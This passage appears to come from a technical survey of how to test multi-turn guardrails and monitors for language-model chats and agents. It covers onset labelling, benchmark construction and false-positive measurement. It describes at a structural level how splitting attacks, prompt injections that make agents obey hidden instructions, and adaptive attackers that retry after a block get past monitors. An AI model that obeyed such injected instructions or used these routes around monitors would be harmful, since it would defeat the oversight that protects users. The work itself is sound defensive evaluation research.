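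Other projects let labellers see later turns. *LALM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a benchmark for spoken dialogues, told raters to consider all the turns before labelling an example. This makes sense for a session label, because the last turn may reveal the purpose of the earlier ones. To label *MindGuard*'s training data, Farinhas and colleagues also gave a language model all the user turns at once. They did this to get better labels, although the finished classifier would never see later turns.

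Both kinds of onset are useful. The onset from a full reading is when the harmful course began, and the onset from prefixes is when a careful reader could first have recognised it. In the payment fraud case, these might be turns 2 and 4, and a classifier could hardly avoid that two-turn delay without flagging ordinary questions.

None of these studies had people label the same sessions both in full and from prefixes, so the typical size of the hindsight effect is unknown. Researchers could measure it fairly easily by randomly assigning annotators to one of the two conditions.

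### Language models as labellers

Pramod and colleagues used a language model, Claude Opus 5, to label the evidence onset in their splitting attacks. No person labelled the traces (their term for recorded sessions). Before labelling, the researchers removed the attacker's stated goal and the onset label inherited from the source dataset. For each trace, the model returned a message number, a type of harm, a one-line reason and a confidence rating. In 23 cases, the onset came after the point where the agent committed to the overall goal, so the researchers moved it back to that point.

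The main advantage of labeling with a model is speed. One pass over 229 traces took about three minutes, and it spared people from reading a lot of harmful material. However, the provider's safety filters stopped some batches, so the researchers had to get ratings for 42 traces another way.

To check the labels, the researchers had 40 traces labelled again:

| Second labeller | Same message | Same decision on whether to change the inherited label |
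|---|---|---|
| Another run of Claude Opus 5 | 37 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27 of 40 (67.5%) | 33 of 40 |

The high agreement between two runs of the same model shows that it is consistent, but both runs could contain the same mistakes. The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol is more informative. Allowing a difference of one announcement raised agreement only from 27 to 30 traces, so most disagreements were not between neighbouring announcements. According to Pramod and colleagues, the models' labels differed mainly on whether an action was concretely harmful. A clearer definition of harm would probably help more than a better rule for choosing between neighbouring messages.

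The researchers also had an earlier set of onset labels for 548 traces. When they relabelled these traces blind, they moved the onset in 294, by a median of three messages later, and found no concretely harmful action in 42 other traces. It isn't clear how much of this change came from hiding the goal, but one would expect later onsets if knowing the goal makes early steps look more suspicious. The blind model still read each trace to the end, so blinding didn't completely remove hindsight.

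Inherited labels can also be wrong. Pramod and colleagues estimate that the source dataset's label came too late on about 17% of traces, often because it marked the second occurrence of a damaging action instead of the first.

Subramanian and colleagues compared model labels with human judgement more directly. Two people reviewed 182 conversations that an automated pipeline had labelled unsafe. For 95 of these, the pipeline had also replaced part of the user's text with something neutral, rerun the conversation, and found that the judge's unsafe score fell substantially. Both people confirmed the unsafe label in 80 of the 95 (84%). For another 86, the pipeline relied on a language model's verdict without strong evidence from such a rerun, and both people confirmed only 36 (42%). In 40 of the 86, neither person considered the outcome unsafe.

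That is a serious error rate for a test set, because a guardrail that correctly didn't flag those 40 conversations would be scored with 40 misses. The judges were fairly small, at 7 and 24 billion parameters, so stronger models might do better. The choice of judge also made a big difference. When the researchers reran the same 182 conversations, the original judges labeled 99 of the final replies unsafe, while a different model labeled only 51 unsafe.

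Some of the variation is noise. *HRGuard* (Tan, Igarashi and Echizen, 2026) had a model judge identical replies to potential victims of manipulation more than once. In one case it counted 86.2% of the replies as protective the first time and 83.6% the second. A difference of two or three points between guardrails could therefore come entirely from the judge. Running the judge several times and taking a majority vote, as Farinhas and colleagues did, reduces this noise but not a consistent bias.

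Cheaper automatic labels can fail if they measure the wrong thing. Mishra and colleagues use a list of keywords to detect refusals, as one input to their guardrail. On 200 turns, its labels agreed with those of Llama Guard 3 on only 11.5%, with a kappa of 0.00. The keywords are meant to detect refusal and hedging, while Llama Guard detects unsafe content, and a reply can be safe without being a refusal. The low agreement means that one set of labels can't replace the other, though it doesn't establish which was right.

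Using an existing guardrail to label the test set is also risky. Subramanian and colleagues ran two guardrails, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma, on 8,057 jailbreak conversations that the source dataset labeled positive. Llama Guard flagged 926 and ShieldGemma flagged 1,029, but only 255 conversations were flagged by both. If either guardrail had supplied the labels, the other would have scored very poorly against them.

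Given these results, a reasonable approach is to have a model label everything and have experts label a random sample without first seeing the model's labels. The sample should include sessions the model labeled harmless, because experts who reviewed only the sessions it labeled harmful would never find the harmful ones it missed.

### What an error of one turn does to a delay figure

Suppose a classifier first flags sessions 1, 2 and 3 at turns 5, 7 and 5. The delays depend on whose onsets the tester uses:

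| Session | First flag | Delay from A's onset | Delay from B's onset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | +1 | 0 |
| 2 | 7 | +1 | +1 |
| 3 | 5 | +2 | −2 |
| Mean | | +1.3 | −0.3 |

The classifier is late in all three sessions under A's labels, but on time or early in two of them under B's. In session 1, a one-turn difference in the onset label changes whether the flag counts as late.

Random onset errors tend to cancel in the mean over a large test set, but consistent errors don't. If hindsight leads labelers to mark every onset one turn too early, the classifier looks one turn too slow, however large the test set is. Random errors can still distort the share of flags counted as on time, because they can put sessions near the cutoff on the wrong side.

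Comparisons between classifiers are less sensitive to disagreement about the onset turn. If a second classifier flags each of these sessions one turn earlier, its mean delay is one turn shorter under either annotator's labels, because subtracting one delay from the other cancels the onset. This works only for sessions that both classifiers flag.

Onset errors can also affect the classifier's training. *CompanionSafe* builds training examples from the earliest assistant turn that a judge cites as evidence of harm. It labels the conversation up to the previous assistant turn as safe and the conversation including the cited turn as unsafe. If the onset label is one turn late, a conversation that already contains the harm can enter the training data as safe, which teaches the classifier to flag harm late.

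Evaluators can compare a classifier with people by scoring each human annotator as if they were a classifier, using the other annotators' labels as the reference. If people typically differ by a turn, a classifier with a mean delay of one turn may be about as quick as a person. Areias and colleagues report a mean difference of 1.90 turns between their classifier and the annotators, with a median of zero. They measured from the earliest turn that any annotator flagged in each conversation, so a typical psychologist annotator would also have shown some delay by this measure.

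## How are test attacks built so that their start is known?

Testers can avoid disagreements between labellers by choosing the labels before the conversation starts. In controlled red-teaming, the tester plays the attacker or writes a program that does. If the tester decides when the attacker starts pursuing the harmful goal, they know both the intent and the onset turn.

The tester directly controls only the attacker's side. Whether any harm happens depends on the assistant, which may refuse, misunderstand, or do more than the user asked. Some testers write the assistant's replies themselves, while others let a real model answer and keep only the attacks that work. Writing more of the conversation generally makes the labels more certain but the conversation less realistic.

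### Templates

CRA-Bench is the most tightly controlled of these test sets. Mishra and colleagues wrote templates for each family of attacks, and a script fills in the details. The template for splitting attacks has settings for the session length T (8, 12, 16 or 20 turns), the number of fragments k (4, 6 or 8) and the escalation rate (0.5, 0.7 or 0.9). The script also picks a forbidden goal from a fixed list. The first T − k turns are harmless questions, and each of the next k turns contains one fragment of the goal. These already add up to T, so the request to combine the fragments has to share the final turn with the last fragment. The onset is the first fragment:

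onset = T − k + 1

With 8 turns and 4 fragments, the onset is turn 5 (8 − 4 + 1). Across the settings, the onset ranges from turn 1 (8 fragments in 8 turns, with no harmless opening) to turn 17 (4 fragments in 20 turns). The escalation rate doesn't affect the onset.

The first release has 1,200 sessions of eight turns each. Half are attacks and half are harmless sessions on matched topics. The attacks come from three families, with 200 in each: splitting, gradually wearing down the assistant's refusals, and collecting facts about a person. A later version has 2,000 sessions and five families. The script uses a fixed random seed, so anyone who runs it should get the same sessions. Each session's record includes its onset and settings.

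Once someone has written the templates, generating new sessions takes almost no work and nobody has to read them to label them, but the sessions are repetitive. The first release has 9,600 user turns but only 1,197 different user texts, one of which appears 200 times. The assistant turns are even more repetitive, with 464 different texts. All of this comes from 75 templates, so a classifier trained on some of the sessions could do well on the others by recognising the wording. Mishra and colleagues later paraphrased the templates to test for this.

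The onsets are also very regular. If most attacks in a test set start at turn 5, a classifier that flags every session at turn 5, regardless of content, will have an excellent detection delay. Only the harmless sessions would reveal this flaw, because the classifier would flag them too.

The most serious limitation is that the assistant's replies also come from templates. No real assistant received these requests, so a positive label reflects what the template's author intended, and a real assistant might have refused at the first fragment.

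### Completing seeds with a model

Pramod and colleagues wrote less of the conversation themselves. They started from seeds, which are existing outlines or openings of attacks, and had a language model write the rest. Their benchmark has 6,219 sessions:

| Part | Sessions | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Main splitting attacks | 1,165 | 582 attacks and 583 harmless multi-step tasks |
| Hard splitting attacks | 582 | The same attacks with harmless requests mixed in |
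| Refusal twins | 1,644 | Copies of main attacks that end early with a refusal |
| Prompt injections | 2,828 | 1,881 where the agent obeys and 947 where it refuses |

The seeds for the splitting attacks come from DecomposedHarm, a 2025 dataset by Yueh-Han Chen and colleagues. Each seed divides a harmful goal into three to thirteen user requests, with a median of seven, and marks the request at which the goal becomes achievable. This is the last request in 479 of the 582 seeds. In the others, up to six more requests follow it.

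Pramod and colleagues put an empty slot after each request. Gemma 4 26B-A4B, an open-weight model from Google, fills the slots in order with the agent's messages, tool calls and made-up results for those calls, so no tool runs. The goal onset is the agent's message that answers the marked request.

For the hard version, the researchers insert a harmless request into each gap between harmful ones with probability 0.5. This raises the average length of an attack from about 30 messages to 42. The insertion is noticeable in 94 of the 582 sessions, where two almost identical user messages appear in a row, often because the harmful and harmless tasks begin with the same background search.

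The prompt injections start from published logs of agents in AgentDojo, an earlier benchmark. The researchers cut each log soon after the agent receives the hidden instruction, and Gemma writes one of three kinds of continuation. The agent obeys the instruction and finishes the user's task (938 sessions), obeys it and abandons the user's task (943), or refuses it and finishes the user's task (947).

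A fixed rule places the onset at the first message that Gemma wrote, unless the researchers kept the agent's next step from the original log and that step already follows the hidden instruction. A program then checks that the onset message acts on the instruction. The researchers regenerated 426 sessions that failed this check, up to ten times each, and dropped one that never passed.

A less obvious artefact of this method is that the writing style often changes at the onset. In 1,744 of the 1,881 successful injections, the onset is the first message that Gemma wrote, and the log before it usually came from another model, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A classifier could respond to this change, which would make its timing look better than it would be in real use. The refused injections contain the same change, so it shouldn't help a classifier tell harmful sessions from harmless ones.

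### Checking what the model wrote

Pramod and colleagues ran several checks on the generated text. In the hard version, 79 of the 582 sessions at first failed a completeness check, mostly because Gemma left tool results empty more often in long sessions. After regeneration, 15 sessions still failed, and the researchers repaired these one tool result at a time. Gemma also checked whether each step was coherent and answered the request. It flagged only five of the hard sessions and none of the main ones, though a model may rate its own writing too favorably.

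In 1,639 of the 1,881 injection attacks, a program found a tool call that carried out the hidden instruction. The researchers kept the other 242 because the onset label depends only on the agent committing to the hidden instruction, which the earlier check had confirmed. In the failures they inspected, the program had been too strict. For example, it missed calls where the agent had paraphrased a phone number or used a display name instead of a user ID.

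A bigger concern is that the researchers gave Gemma the attacker's final goal when it wrote the splitting attacks. They did this because single requests are often ambiguous. As a result, the agent sometimes acts on the goal before the user has asked it to. This is one reason they added a separate label for evidence onset.

To test whether classifiers were picking up on this leak, the researchers regenerated 50 attacks with the goal hidden. One classifier's AUROC after eight messages fell only from 0.885 to 0.881, and it flagged 40 of the attacks instead of 42. This is somewhat reassuring, but 34 of those 40 first flags fell on user messages, which were identical in both versions, so the test provides little evidence about classifiers that score only the agent's messages.

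The whole benchmark took 17,699 successful calls to Gemma, which the researchers estimate at 8 to 11 hours on one H200, a high-end graphics processor. Retries added another hour or two. They estimate that adding a new type of attack would take about ten H200 hours, plus a set of seeds, a prompt and a way to place the onset. The method needs little compute, but it relies on one model to write nearly all the agent's messages and simulate the tools, so a classifier that does well may be partly adapted to Gemma's habits.

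### Searching for attacks that succeed

The Multi-Turn Intent Dataset, which Shen and colleagues built to train and test TurnGate, uses replies from a real assistant. It starts from 400 harmful and 400 harmless goals, split equally between chemistry and cybersecurity. The goals come from WildJailbreak, a public dataset that includes harmless requests that use similar words to the harmful ones.

For each harmful goal, an attacking program searches a tree of possible conversations:

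1. It proposes one or more possible next questions and sends them to the assistant, GPT-5.2.
2. A judge that knows the goal decides whether the conversation, including the new reply, contains enough information to achieve it.
3. If it does, the search stops, and this turn becomes the closure turn.
4. If the assistant refuses or says nothing useful, the program goes back to an earlier point and tries another branch.

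The researchers save the path from the first question to the closure turn as one conversation. The dataset has 8,000 harmful and 8,000 harmless conversations, with 20 for each goal. The public release, Graph-COM's *TurnGate*, stores each conversation as a separate record.

The tester chooses the goal here but not the onset, which depends on what the assistant reveals. The onset label is therefore only as reliable as the judge that assigns it. To check the label, Shen and colleagues had a second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rejudge the closure turn, and they verified that the conversation was still insufficient one turn earlier.

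This approach probably takes more compute per session than filling in a template, because the program generates branches that it then abandons. It also produces many variations on few goals. Shen and colleagues put all conversations about a goal in the same set (training, validation or test), so no goal appears in both training and testing. But the test set has 15% of the goals, so its roughly 1,200 harmful conversations cover only about 60 harmful goals. Treating those conversations as independent would make the results look more precise than they are.

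Two other artefacts affect the measurement of delay: every attack succeeds, and every attack stops at the closure turn. The onset is therefore always the last turn, so a classifier can flag an attack early, on time or not at all, but never late. A classifier that would have flagged the attack one turn later is counted as missing it.

When the assistant refuses a question, the search program goes back and leaves that exchange out of the saved conversation. A real attacker who keeps trying in the same chat leaves the refusals in the conversation. Those refusals could help a classifier detect the attack, but the saved conversations can't test whether it uses them.

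### Human red-teamers

Human attackers can improvise in ways that a template can't. Scale AI's Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks is an early collection of human-written attacks, from the 2024 paper *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* by Nathaniel Li and colleagues. It is now mainly of historical interest as a test set, because its attackers were responding to the assistants of 2024. A current assistant might refuse the second message, and the attacker would then have written a different third one.

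With human red-teamers, the session label can come from the assignment, since the tester has agreed to pursue a harmful goal. The onset is harder to establish, because a tester who improvises may have no planned first step and may not know until later which question was useful. Testers could mark the turn where they start pursuing the goal as they send it, which would at least record their intention at the time. Otherwise, someone has to label the onset in hindsight.

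In later datasets, "human" can describe different parts of the process. Mishra and colleagues describe the 750 attacks they took from CoSafe, a 2024 dataset, as human-written. Each attack has three user turns.

*SafeTy Reasoning Elicitation Alignment for Multi-Turn Dialogues*, by contrast, relies on people for annotation. Its 2,177 dialogues use published attack strategies against GPT-4 models. Annotators marked each turn for attack intent and, where they found it, assigned one or more of 37 harm categories and a severity from 0 to 10. The first turn marked for intent could serve as the onset, but the annotators knew the attacker's objective from the start, so they may have marked intent too early.

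Human red-teaming is usually the most expensive method, because people have to write the attacks and read the replies, some of which are unpleasant or dangerous. The attacks also reflect the habits of whoever took part. A small team may reuse the same few tricks, and paid testers probably persist longer after a refusal than most people would.

### When the attack doesn't go to plan

The actual start of harm can differ from the planned onset even if the tester follows the plan exactly. Suppose a tester scripts the payment fraud from the running example and expects the agent to agree at turn 4 to open the mailbox. The agent refuses, the user rewords the request, and the agent agrees at turn 6. A classifier that flags the session at turn 5 is one turn late relative to the planned onset but one turn early relative to the actual start. If the agent never agrees, no harmful action occurs, and whether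 the flag is correct depends on how the tester labels refused attacks.

The three generated test sets are built to contain successful attacks, which reduces this problem. CRA-Bench scripts the assistant's replies. Pramod and colleagues told Gemma to play an agent that fails to recognise the splitting attack and carries out the requests, although some of those attacks still contain no concretely harmful action. Shen and colleagues discard the attempts that fail. These methods make the labels cleaner but leave out failed attacks, which are likely to be common in real traffic.

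Pramod and colleagues added some failed attacks back by making "refusal twins", which are copies of attacks that end in a refusal. They took 548 of the main splitting attacks and made three copies of each. One copy stops where the harmful action would begin, one where the agent would commit to the overall goal, and one at a random point in between. Gemma then wrote a short refusal to end each copy. The 1,644 twins have only 1,324 different endings because sometimes there was no separate point in between, or all three points were the same.

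A tester who uses a real assistant can handle this more simply by recording both the planned onset, which comes from the script, and the actual onset, which comes from labelling what the assistant did. Sessions with a planned onset but no actual one are failed attacks.

### What a recording leaves out

All of these test sets consist of finished transcripts, so if a classifier flags turn 5 of a recorded session, turns 6 to 8 stay the same. In a live system that blocks flagged turns, the user would have seen a refusal at turn 5 and might have left, reworded the question or opened a new chat. The transcript can show when the first flag would have come, but not how the conversation would have gone after a block.

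This matters most for determined attackers. Shen, Wei and colleagues (2026) explain on the *TurnGate* project page that a live attacker can respond to a block by going back and trying another route. They tested this by running the attacking program against GPT-5.2 with TurnGate in place. On recorded conversations, TurnGate had missed 17.7% of the attacks. Against the live attacker, 26% of attacks succeeded when the program had one round of five attempts, and just under 68% when it had five rounds. The recorded and live figures measure different things because the live attacker gets many chances at each goal, but real attackers often do too.

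A live test still depends on how realistic the attacker is. The attacking program keeps going where some people would get bored, worry about losing their account or give up after one refusal. The test also gives no information about harmless users who get blocked by mistake. Some will reword the question and carry on, others will stop using the product, and only a trial with real users can measure how many do each.

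## Which harmless sessions does the test need?

A classifier's false-positive rate depends on which harmless sessions the tester chose. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* used the same 537 human-written jailbreaks throughout and changed only the harmless sessions. Its detector's AUROC was 0.98 with 183 synthetic chats on subjects like cooking and travel, but 0.76 with 2,000 real conversations from WildChat. A threshold chosen on the synthetic chats flagged more than 90% of the real ones.

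Some of that drop may come from length. The synthetic chats were mostly two turns long, while the researchers sampled WildChat to match the attacks' lengths. The comparison changes both the realism and the length of the negatives, and a difference in length alone can ruin a test.

### When counting turns is enough

Mishra and colleagues ran their guardrail on 1,800 sessions from CoSafe, of which 750 are positive and 1,050 are negative. Every positive has three user turns and every negative has one, so a classifier that only counts user turns would therefore get an AUROC of 1.0.

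Mishra and colleagues' guardrail had an AUROC of 0.9999 on CoSafe. Its score is a weighted sum of three signals: how far the conversation has drifted from its opening, how much sensitive information has accumulated, and whether the assistant is refusing less often. The harmless sessions had only one turn, so they couldn't drift from their opening and scored almost exactly zero. Without the drift signal, the AUROC fell to 0.79. The researchers accept that the near-perfect figure doesn't show that the score detects harm, and they use CoSafe only as a diagnostic.

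Another problem is that many of the negatives are direct attacks. They count as negative only because the user asks for something harmful straight away instead of working up to it. A good guardrail should flag them, so the share of negatives it flags is not a useful false-positive rate. When GPT-4o-mini judged the transcripts, its AUROC was only 0.66, and at 90% recall it flagged 91% of the negatives. Many of those flags were probably correct.

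No harmful session in CoSafe has the same length as a harmless one, so the dataset can't be used to compare sessions of equal length. Mishra and colleagues instead replaced the harmless sessions with 132 conversations of exactly three user turns each from ShareGPT, a collection of chats that ChatGPT users chose to share.

| Score | AUROC on CoSafe | AUROC with length-matched negatives |
|---|---|---|
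| Number of user turns | 1.0 | about 0.5 |
| Fused drift score | 0.9999 | 0.083 |

An AUROC of 0.083 means that a randomly chosen attack outscored a randomly chosen harmless chat in only about one pair in twelve. A threshold low enough to catch 90% of the attacks would also flag 98% of the harmless chats.

The ranking reversed because the drift signal measures change of topic, and ordinary people change topic a lot. Someone might ask for a birthday message, then help with a spreadsheet, then a pasta recipe, so a harmless session can have high drift. A CoSafe attack tends to drift less because it stays on one subject, with later messages referring back to earlier ones. This flaw didn't show up with the original negatives because they were too short to change topic.

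Even when the harmless chats match the attacks in length, the two come from different collections, so a trained classifier could learn to use writing style as a shortcut for telling them apart.

### Benign twins

A benign twin is a harmless session written to match a particular attack, or kind of attack, in topic, length and wording. If the match is good, the classifier can only tell the two apart by detecting the harm. CRA-Bench has one twin for each attack. One family of its attacks hides a harmful request among long harmless passages, and the twins for that family cover the same mix of topics without the request.

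A model can also write the twins. *SafeDream* (2026), a system for detecting jailbreaks early, took the topic from the first user message of each attack and had GPT-4o write a harmless conversation on it with a similar number of turns. Three classifiers then checked every turn, and GPT-4o wrote the conversation again if any of them flagged a turn.

That check removes some harmful twins, but it also removes harmless ones that confuse a classifier, which are the most important ones for a false-positive test. The test would therefore underestimate the false-positive rate of a guardrail similar to the three checkers. The attacks in *SafeDream* also come from a different generator than the twins, so the two may differ in style even when their topics match.

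A twin can differ from its attack in a way the tester didn't intend. In one of CRA-Bench's families, the user collects facts about a person until they add up to a breach of privacy. The attacks are about fictional people, while the harmless twins are about historical figures such as Marie Curie and Alan Turing. The fused score relies partly on software that recognises names of people and places, which found more names in the twins. As a result, the twins usually scored higher than the attacks, and the AUROC on this family was 0.159. The drift signal's AUROC was 0.000, meaning that every twin scored higher than every attack.

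The fused score is part of the problem, because it counts names whether or not the facts are private. GPT-4o-mini ranked the same sessions perfectly from the transcripts. But the twins are also part of the problem, because a classifier could do well by learning that famous names are safe. CRA-Net, the trained network that Mishra and colleagues built to replace the weighted sum, may have learned something like this. Its AUROC on this family was 1.00 when its training data included the family and 0.00 when it didn't. Twins with only harmless questions about fictional people would have been a fairer match.

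The fused score was almost perfect on the other two families (AUROC 0.985 and 1.000), but its overall AUROC was 0.598, not far above chance. Testers should report each family separately, or a fault in one set of twins will look like a general weakness.

### Hard negatives on sensitive subjects

Hard negatives are harmless sessions that resemble attacks closely enough to cause false alarms. Some resemble attacks in subject, such as a nurse asking about overdoses or a novelist asking how a poisoner might get caught. Others resemble them in structure. Hu and colleagues generated harmless conversations that become more complex, change topic and run long, because naturally occurring safe chats are rarely structured like a jailbreak.

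*TRACE* includes both hard and easy negatives. For the hard ones, it takes single harmless prompts that touch on harmful subjects and adds up to three earlier exchanges that escalate towards each prompt. A classifier that treats any escalation as an attack will flag these sessions. The easy negatives are 2,400 ordinary conversations on non-sensitive topics.

Shen and colleagues built TurnGate's matched negatives for a similar purpose. They want the monitor to let a user explore a sensitive subject for several turns without an early refusal, and only negatives on such subjects can test whether it does.

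Including harmless sessions that are hard to classify should raise the false-positive rate, though the increase can be small. In *HE-Guardrail* (2026), a study of guardrails for encrypted conversations, Llama Guard rejected 1.4% (11 of 805) of ordinary prompts and 2.2% (22 of 1,000) of prompts from OR-Bench, a set designed to provoke needless refusals. With so few rejections, the difference could be due to chance, and the prompts were single messages rather than multi-turn sessions.

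It's best to report false positive rates for hard and ordinary negatives separately. Suppose a classifier flags 10% of hard negatives and 0.2% of ordinary ones. If the test set has equal numbers of each, the combined rate is 5.1%, which describes neither group. The tester could also move the combined rate almost anywhere between 0.2% and 10% by changing the mix.

Hard negatives also need more careful labelling than ordinary ones. Whether the novelist's last question goes too far depends on the policy, and if annotators can't agree on whether it does, a flag is weak evidence that the classifier made a mistake.

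### Attacks that end in a refusal

Pramod and colleagues tested their refusal twins, copies of attacks that end in a refusal, with two kinds of prompted monitor. In an action-framed monitor, a language model rates how harmful the agent's current action is. In an intent-framed monitor, it rates how malicious the user's tasks are taken together. They set each monitor's threshold to flag at most 10% of ordinary harmless sessions.

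When the refusal came at the evidence onset, just before the agent would first have done something harmful, the action-framed monitors still flagged 28–48% of twins on most of the underlying models. The intent-framed monitor flagged 82–99% on nine of the ten models that ran it. The results with Gemma 4 as the underlying model, alongside two ready-made guardrails, were:

| Monitor | Flagged when the refusal is at the evidence onset | Flagged when it is at the goal onset |
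|---|---|---|
| Action-framed, current message only | 28% | 65% |
| Action-framed, full prefix | 47% | 83% |
| Intent-framed, full prefix | 95% | 97% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 31% | 71% |
| Qwen3Guard | 36% | 60% |

The intent-framed monitor gave even the refusals high scores, usually between 8 and 9.3 out of 10. When an agent declines because a series of tasks looks like fraud, its refusal is further evidence that the user wants to commit fraud. Llama Guard 4 and Qwen3Guard scored the refusals as safe, so their flags came from earlier messages.

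These flags are errors if the session label is based on the assistant's acts, at least for twins that stop at the evidence onset, but not if it is based on the user's intent. Under an intent-based label, the intent-framed monitor's 82–99% would be its recall, and it would go from the worst monitor on these sessions to the best without any change in its scores.

Pramod and colleagues accept that a monitor looking for harmful requests can reasonably treat these sessions as suspicious. But they object that flagging an attack the agent was about to refuse prevents no harm and takes up reviewers' time.

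A twin and its original are identical up to the refusal, so a live classifier cannot distinguish them before then. A flag on a preparatory step counts towards recall in the original and as a false positive in the twin. To do well on both under an act-based label, the classifier has to flag only once the harmful step occurs. An operator who wants early warning will therefore have to tolerate many flags on refused attacks.

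Twins in which the agent refuses later shouldn't count as harmless, even under an act-based label. In a twin of the phishing session cut at the goal onset, the agent would refuse only the last step, after it had done serious harm. Pramod and colleagues treat flags between the evidence onset and the refusal as valid. These flags account for the whole rise from 47% to 83% for the action-framed monitor with the full prefix.

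Sessions in which the agent refused a prompt injection make a cleaner test, because the user is innocent. The harmful and harmless sessions both contain the hidden instruction, so a classifier can't tell them apart just by detecting it. With Gemma 4, the intent-framed monitor had an AUROC of 0.52, close to chance, while the action-framed monitor with the same prefix had 0.985. The intent-framed monitor would probably have scored much higher if the harmless sessions had been ordinary agent sessions without any injection.

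### Ordinary traffic

An operator can't use any of these matched negatives to estimate how often the classifier will interrupt ordinary users. That estimate requires real conversations. The usual public sources are ShareGPT, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, which contains chats from a public site where people try out different models.

*Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* notes that WildChat, a dataset of real conversations, contains genuine jailbreaks as well as harmless discussion of sensitive subjects. If a tester labels all of it harmless, some correct flags will count as false positives.

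A common remedy is to remove chats that contain unsafe keywords, as Mishra and colleagues did with ShareGPT. One version of CRA-Net then flagged none of 1,000 sessions. The trouble is that the filter also removes the nurse and the novelist. Suppose 50 of 1,000 chats contain a listed keyword, and five of those are really harmful. The classifier flags 15 of the 45 harmless chats with a keyword and five of the 950 chats without one:

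| Harmless chats in the test | Flagged | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| All 995 | 20 | 2.0% |
| The 950 left after filtering | 5 | 0.5% |

The filter makes the classifier look four times better, although users would see no difference. A better method is to keep all the conversations and have people read the ones the classifier flags. In this example, they would read at most 25 conversations and could then remove the harmful ones from the count.

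The harmless sessions should also resemble the product's own traffic. Albrethsen and colleagues used 800 harmless conversations, 200 from each of four sources: general chat from LMSYS-Chat-1M, function calling (where the assistant uses software tools), instruction following, and conversations with a helpful assistant. They noticed a few false positives in complex function-calling sessions, perhaps because technical instructions look like malicious code. A company that sells a coding agent should care more about that group than about the average over all four. Public chats are only a stand-in for the company's own logs, and Mishra and colleagues say they haven't tested their false-positive rates on customer data.

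### Checks for shortcuts

Before trusting a guardrail's AUROC, a tester should find out how well a much simpler score does on the same sessions.

The easiest check is to score each session by its number of turns alone and compute the AUROC, which should be close to 0.5. CRA-Bench passes because all its sessions have eight user turns. The sessions that Albrethsen and colleagues used would probably fail, since the median is seven turns for attacks and four for harmless conversations. If a classifier ignored content and had a 5% chance of flagging each turn, it would flag about 30% of seven-turn sessions and 19% of four-turn ones, which could look like a slight ability to detect attacks. The hard splitting attacks in Pramod and colleagues' benchmark have a similar problem, averaging 42 messages, compared with 28 for the harmless sessions.

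For the second check, the tester trains a simple text classifier to tell attacks from harmless sessions using only the opening user message, and tests it on sessions kept out of training. When the harm starts later, the opening should contain little evidence of it, so a high AUROC suggests that the two groups differ in style or source. A high AUROC doesn't always mean the test set is flawed, because some attackers do open with a suspicious message. The tester should therefore read a sample of openings before rebuilding the test set.

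To test topic alone, the tester replaces each session with a label such as "chemistry" or "travel" and trains a classifier to tell attacks from harmless chats using only those labels. If the attacks are about chemistry and the harmless chats are about cooking, the classifier will do very well without seeing any messages. Topic labels should cover the whole session, because twins matched on their first message can move to different subjects later.

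An AUROC far below 0.5 is as much a warning as one far above it. Reversing the fused drift score on the length-matched sessions would give an AUROC of about 0.92, but the reversed score would be detecting people who stick to one subject.

These checks can't prove that a guardrail uses a shortcut, only that one was available. But if a guardrail doesn't clearly beat the best shortcut, its score is weak evidence that it can detect harm. In a small test on WildChat by Mishra and colleagues, counting turns gave an AUROC of 0.68 and the fused score gave 0.59, although with only 59 sessions in each class, the difference could be due to chance.

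## How is the false-positive rate per session measured?

A false-positive rate needs a unit. Suppose 20 people each have five harmless sessions of 20 turns, which makes 100 sessions and 2,000 turns, and the classifier wrongly flags ten of those turns. The rate per turn is 0.5%, but the rates per session and per user depend on where the ten turns fall:

| Where the ten flagged turns fall | Turns flagged | Sessions flagged | Users flagged |
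|---|---|---|---|
| Ten sessions, each by a different user | 0.5% | 10% | 50% |
| Five sessions by the same user | 0.5% | 5% | 5% |
| One session | 0.5% | 1% | 5% |

An operator who blocks individual replies may care most about the false-positive rate per turn. The rate per session matters more if a flag ends the session, and the rate per user matters more if flags can lead to an account suspension.

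### How errors add up over turns

Let p be the chance that the classifier wrongly flags any given turn of a harmless session, and T the number of turns. If the errors are independent, the whole session escapes with probability (1 − p)^T, so

session rate = 1 − (1 − p)^T

If errors are independent across turns, a classifier with a per-turn false-positive rate of p = 0.5% flags about 9.5% of harmless sessions at least once when each session has T = 20 turns. The session rate stays at 0.5%, regardless of length, if errors are fully correlated, so that the classifier flags either every turn of a session or none.

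Real classifiers make errors that are somewhere between independent and fully correlated across turns. A classifier that reads the whole conversation so far sees mostly the same text at turn 11 as at turn 10, so if a nurse's question about overdoses raised the score at turn 10, it will probably raise the score at turn 11 too. Errors are probably more independent when the classifier reads only the latest message, though a session about medicine may still contain several messages that look harmful.

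A tester can estimate the correlation between turns by solving the formula for T with measured rates. If the classifier flags 0.5% of turns and 3% of 20-turn sessions, T is ln(0.97) / ln(0.995), or about 6, so the 20 turns produce as many flagged sessions as six independent turns would.

There is also an exact formula that doesn't assume independence. Let h(t) be the share of harmless sessions that the classifier flags at turn t, among those it hasn't flagged before. Then

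session rate = 1 − (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(T))

This version suits a live system where a flag ends the session, because the later turns never happen. A recorded conversation still contains the turns after the flag, so a tester who reports a per-turn rate should state whether the rate includes them.

In *SentGuard*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how repeated checks add false alarms within a single reply. They gave each reply to a guardrail sentence by sentence and counted a safe reply as a false positive if the guardrail flagged it at any point. On their StreamSafe test set, the version of Qwen3Guard designed for complete replies flagged 45% of safe replies.

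Its F1 score on complete replies from the same test set was 95.3%. F1 combines recall with precision, the share of flags that are correct. If the set has equal numbers of safe and unsafe replies, an F1 that high means the false-positive rate was at most about 10%, so most of the 45% probably came from checking unfinished replies. Some of the increase may be due to unfamiliar input, since a partial reply can look more suspicious than a complete one. The streaming version of Qwen3Guard, which its developers built for unfinished text, flagged 12.6%.

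The same arithmetic applies across a user's sessions. If the session rate is 1% and errors are independent, someone who has 50 harmless sessions in a month has about a 40% chance of at least one flag. In practice, the nurse will get many more flags than someone who asks for recipes. The average can be low even if the classifier constantly interrupts a few people, so reporting how many users receive repeated flags is useful.

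### Reporting the rate by session length

Under independence, a turn rate of 0.5% leads to very different session rates:

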